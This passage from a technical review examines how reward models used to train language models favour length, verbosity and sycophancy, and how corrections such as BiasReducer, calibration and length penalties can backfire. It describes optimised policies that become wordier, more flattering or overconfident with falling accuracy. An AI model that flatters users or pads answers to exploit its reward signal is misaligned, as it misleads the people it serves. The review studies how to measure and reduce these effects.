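The abstract reports three gains for the combined version without naming the benchmarks, and the introduction lists the benchmarks in a different order. RRM normally trains a reward model from the start, so the RRM-based baseline is not a full test of it.

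The correct answer has less of the tested style in all three benchmarks, so overcorrection would raise accuracy on each of them. Results for InternLM2-7B give some evidence that it did. Single edits with λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 raised hard accuracy by 0.4 and 0.8 points, while the value the method chose raised it by 4.4. That value was probably above 1, which turns a reward for the attribute into a penalty. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection against overcorrection, but the main results don't include RM-Bench's easy pairs, which would show how far the correction went.

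The attribute names may also be misleading. For one reward model, the program ranked sycophancy first on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the answers differ in length and Markdown rather than in how much they flatter the user. On held-out data, an attribute's number had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured attribute, so an edit named after one attribute probably removes parts of others. Choosing edits for each dataset still helped on two benchmarks. Applying the edit that performed best on the held-out preference pairs to every dataset gained 6.6 points on RM-Bench, about the same as the single-edit version, but only 10.1 on Arena-StyleConflict and 1.0 on JudgeBiasBench.

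Liu and colleagues also used one corrected reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to select answers from two small policies and to train those policies. In best-of-N selection from 16, 64 and 256 answers, the corrected model picked less wordy answers of similar quality, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. They trained the policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

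| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

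Training with the original reward model made both policies wordier and more flattering. The corrected model prevented most or all of this, and quality was higher for Qwen and unchanged for Llama. These results are better evidence for the correction than the benchmark gains, because a reward model that merely penalised style would be unlikely to maintain quality. However, they come from a single judge and from the reward model that had gained the most on two of the three benchmarks.

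### What each method needs

| Method | Features to name | Examples needed in advance | Access to the reward model | Data from the place of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Length | None | Scores | None |
| Calibration | Any countable feature | None | Scores | A few hundred scored answers |
| Null-space projection | One per direction | A few hundred answers with and without the feature | Final activations | None, but a new direction may be needed |
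| CIRM | Five countable features | 500 labelled preference pairs | Activations in all layers | None |
| SteerRM | One per set of pairs | 500 formatted and plain pairs | Activations in early layers, and a matching sparse autoencoder | None |
| BiasReducer | Seven attributes | About 67,000 labelled preference pairs, and rewrites | Final activations and last layer | One or two hundred unlabelled answers |

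Users who can only send answers to a reward model and receive scores are limited to the fixed penalty and calibration. For users with access to the activations, null-space projection takes the least preparation. It also lets them hold correctness fixed in the pairs used to find its direction, which calibration doesn't allow. BiasReducer initially needs far more data, but users can then apply its corrections to new datasets without collecting labels.

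None of these methods can find a feature that nobody has named. BiasReducer is limited to seven attributes, so it could miss others, such as the preference for triple spaces that Wang and colleagues discovered. Calibration and BiasReducer also fit their corrections to a particular set of answers. If a policy starts to write differently, the typical score at each length and the ranking of attributes can change, and the user has to estimate them again.

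## What happens when a policy is optimised on a corrected reward model

Developers fit most corrections to a fixed set of answers and test them on another fixed set. A policy optimised on the corrected reward model then writes different answers, favouring features that still raise the score. A correction can therefore remove the effect of length on every answer in a test set and still lead to a policy that is overconfident or less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth et al.) proves that tests on fixed answers can't rule this out and gives an example from policy training.

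### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers and to more confident-sounding ones, and a policy's longer answers usually contain more hedging. The reward for length then favours hedged answers, which partly offsets the reward for confidence. If a developer removes the reward for length, the unchanged reward for confidence is no longer offset, so the policy's answers become more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

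Length is also linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 open-ended answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), perhaps because telling people they are wrong takes more explanation. A length penalty could therefore favour open-ended answers that agree with the user. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, siding with the poster had no reliable association with length.

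To classify the outcomes of a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies with the same starting point, one optimised on the original reward model and the other on the corrected one. If y is an answer from the first and y′ an answer from the second, the two quantities of interest are

ΔJ = E[R(x, y′)] − E[R(x, y)],

Δⱼ = E[φⱼ(x, y′)] − E[φⱼ(x, y)].

R is the answer's true quality, so ΔJ is the change in quality that the correction causes. φⱼ is the amount of style feature j, where j is any style feature except the one the correction targets.

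| Change in true quality | Other style features stay the same | Another style feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would do better. Or the feature being corrected for may carry useful information, as length does when longer answers are more complete, in which case a weaker correction usually only limits the harm.

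The last column includes changes in either direction, so a length correction that raised quality and also made the policy less flattering would count as a contaminated success, although few people would object to it.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and they subtracted λ points from its score for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and used four random seeds for each value. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) and those with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

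| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | – | Unchanged |
| Sycophancy | – | No significant change |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Without the penalty, confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning itself.

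MMLU is a multiple-choice test, while TriviaQA requires the policy to write the answer itself. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed the fall in TriviaQA accuracy. The gap between average stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. That label applies whenever confidence changes and quality falls, whether or not one caused the other. Shorter answers may have reduced accuracy directly, for example by leaving out reasoning that helped the policy find the answer. In that case, part of the loss would have occurred even if confidence had stayed the same.

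It is also unclear whether the penalty corrected a bias. By the paper's definition, a correction must bring the reward model's linear reliance on the feature closer to zero. If the model adds g points per 100 tokens, subtracting 8 points per 100 tokens reduces that reliance only when g is greater than 4. The researchers used fixed penalties instead of estimating g, and Fein and colleagues found only weak within-prompt correlations between length and score in the newer reward models, including this one. The trial may therefore show the effect of penalising length heavily rather than the effect of removing a preference for it.

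With four seeds, the result in this setup is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial tested only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a larger policy might write shorter responses without losing accuracy.

### Re-testing calibration with best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested Huang and colleagues' length calibration by using the calibrated scores of five reward models for best-of-N selection. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. However, the within-prompt correlations were negative after calibration in all four leading reward models, and further from zero than before in three of them. On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlations were positive after calibration in all five models, and larger than before in the four leading ones.

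The opposite signs probably arise because calibration mixes answers to different prompts. If AlpacaEval requests that call for long answers also tend to receive higher scores, calibration will subtract too much from the longer answers to each request. Harder maths problems tend to have longer solutions and may receive lower scores, in which case calibration would add points for length.

The effects on quality were mixed. Correction lowered the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of the selected solutions by 3.6 points for one model. Two of these three declines exceeded the margin of error. The researchers measured no other style features in this test, so they could not tell whether overcorrection or harmful substitution caused the declines.

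The within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval were small before and after calibration, so their changes in sign had a limited effect on which answers won. Huang and colleagues' own policies improved, which shows that calibration can help, but a pooled correlation near zero doesn't show whether it has helped.

This re-test is not independent of the null-space study by Fein and colleagues. The two papers share three authors, including both first authors, and report the same pooled figures. The null-space study also presents its method as an alternative to calibration, so the researchers had a stake in the comparison. They do acknowledge that null-space projection lowered quality for one of the five reward models.

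### Identical test results, different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers accuracy, win rates, correlations with style features and any combination of these measures, and it holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, but different starting policies.

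This example uses the same construction, with one sign changed to match the link between length and hedging. A reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, stated confidence and correctness, each measured in standard deviations. Only correctness contributes to true quality, and the correction removes length from the score. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated.

In each starting policy's answers, the features are normally distributed, and confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. The policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two. For a reward with weights w, a starting policy with covariance matrix Σ and a mean of zero ends up with a mean of

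Σw / β.

At β = 1, each feature's average therefore moves by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features. If length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, the original reward model raises average confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the corrected one raises it by 1, so the correction adds 0.5. The correction lowers average length by 1 in all four cases.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
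|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases because it doesn't involve the starting policy. Optimisation does use the policy's own answers, and its outcomes differ because the policies tend to write different ones. For example, Policy D's longer answers are more often correct, so removing the reward for length also reduces correctness.

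In the published proof, length and the second style feature are positively correlated. The second feature therefore falls after the correction, which counts as substitution only because the definition includes changes in either direction. If the correlation is negative, as in the example, the second feature rises and the argument still works.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 preferences each, which produced the predicted outcomes. This confirms the formulas but doesn't show how often real corrections fail. As practical evidence that benchmark scores can mislead, they cite a study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. That result could have causes other than substitution.

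The proof also requires the test answers to differ from those of the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy, an evaluator who knows β can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy will write. This is practical only when optimisation is mild. If the scores are normally distributed, the weighted sample has an effective size of 37% of the original when their standard deviation equals β, and about 0.01% when it is three times β. In the length-penalty trial, β was only 0.02.

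Another limitation of accuracy is that it depends only on which answer scores higher. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the example, doubling the scores would double every change in the table. Corrections often change the spread of the scores. Removing length from the sum reduces the standard deviation on the test set from 1.73 to 1.41, so the corrected model exerts less pressure on the policy at the same β.

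The data used to fit a correction can also determine the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward model that responded differently to a style feature at low and high levels. When they fitted the correction to answers with an average amount of the feature, they estimated a reliance of +1.0, and the correction led to harmful substitution. When they used answers with little of the feature, they estimated −1.4, so the correction added a reward for the feature and led to a contaminated success.

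### What measuring the optimised policy adds

A second theorem states that an evaluator can identify the outcome by also examining answers from the two optimised policies. The proof is short, because ΔJ and Δⱼ define the outcomes and both are averages over those answers. Anyone who measures them can read the outcome from the table of definitions. They are difficult to measure for open-ended requests, because nobody has a direct measure of true quality and someone has to decide which style features to track.

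The result covers only the features on that list. Lamparth and colleagues say that a clean result certifies "no substitution within the measured panel". In their own trial, for example, an evaluator who tracked only length, sycophancy and MMLU accuracy would have found shorter answers and no harm. Averages can also hide changes. If half of a policy's answers became more confident and the other half less confident, the mean would stay the same.

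Sampling error also affects whether a study finds substitution. Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. Small studies have wider margins than large ones, so they are more likely to find no substitution. Tracking more features makes it more likely that a study will find substitution by chance. If an evaluator tests five independent features at the 5% level and none has really changed, there is still a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have.

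Developers can also add preferences on the optimised policy's answers to the reward model's training data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) did this repeatedly, each time training a new reward model on the combined data and optimising the initial policy again. An unwanted bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth round largely suppressed it. The policy's win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round, because the bias and answer quality were strongly correlated.

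### The review of 30 published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none gave enough evidence to establish success under the review's definition. In five, including those on the calibration and null-space methods, quality fell in at least one setting. The declines for these two methods appeared in the re-test. Another 12 reported better quality after optimisation or selection, but did not report how a stated list of other style features changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's quality.

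This finding shows only that evidence is missing, so some of the 12 methods may have succeeded completely. Whether the standard is reasonable depends on the claim. If researchers say that a method removes a bias without side effects, they should look for side effects in the policy. A developer who only wants better answers may accept a contaminated success, especially if the other change is small or welcome.

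None of the 30 works measured stated confidence in an optimised policy, which is the most serious omission. Many of them aim to reduce length, and a policy can shorten its answers by dropping hedges. Reward models already tend to penalise hedging, so a length correction would add to the pressure on the policy to hedge less.

### Evidence from BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues obtained a more favourable result when they trained two policies on a reward model corrected with BiasReducer. Both policies were less wordy and less flattering than when trained on the original reward model, without losing judged quality.

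One of the two policies, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was also used in the length-penalty trial, so the two experiments are fairly comparable. Its answers were 8% shorter with BiasReducer's correction than with the original reward model, whereas the strongest penalty in the length-penalty trial shortened them by 17%. The original reward model in the BiasReducer experiment had also made the policy's answers longer, so there was an increase for the correction to remove. A milder correction of a real preference may cause fewer side effects than a heavy penalty.

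The two results are compatible, however, because Liu and colleagues did not report stated confidence or factual accuracy, the measures that worsened in the length-penalty trial. The language model that judged quality may also have overlooked factual errors in fluent answers. BiasReducer can correct for confidence and hedging together with length. This could prevent the policy from becoming overconfident, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

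As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the length-penalty trial, so the direct evidence that a length correction can cause overconfidence comes from one research group and one policy.

### How to test a correction on policies

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies from different model families. The following procedure is based on their advice and the problems described above.

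1. Fit the correction to differences between answers to the same prompt, so that arbitrary differences in score level between prompts can't affect it. Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.
2. Optimise each starting policy once on the original reward model and once on the corrected one, with the same prompts and settings. Best-of-N is the cheapest option, but it can only select from answers that the policy already writes. Short reinforcement learning runs with several seeds can reveal larger changes.
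3. Measure correctness on questions with known answers, including some that the policy must answer in its own words. With 1,000 questions and accuracies near 50%, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A fall of 15 points would be obvious, but a fall of 2 points would not.
4. Measure the changes in length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and report their margins of error. Compare confidence with correctness, because a policy that has become more accurate has good reason to sound more confident.
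5. If correctness falls, repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. If one of them gives better results than the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information.
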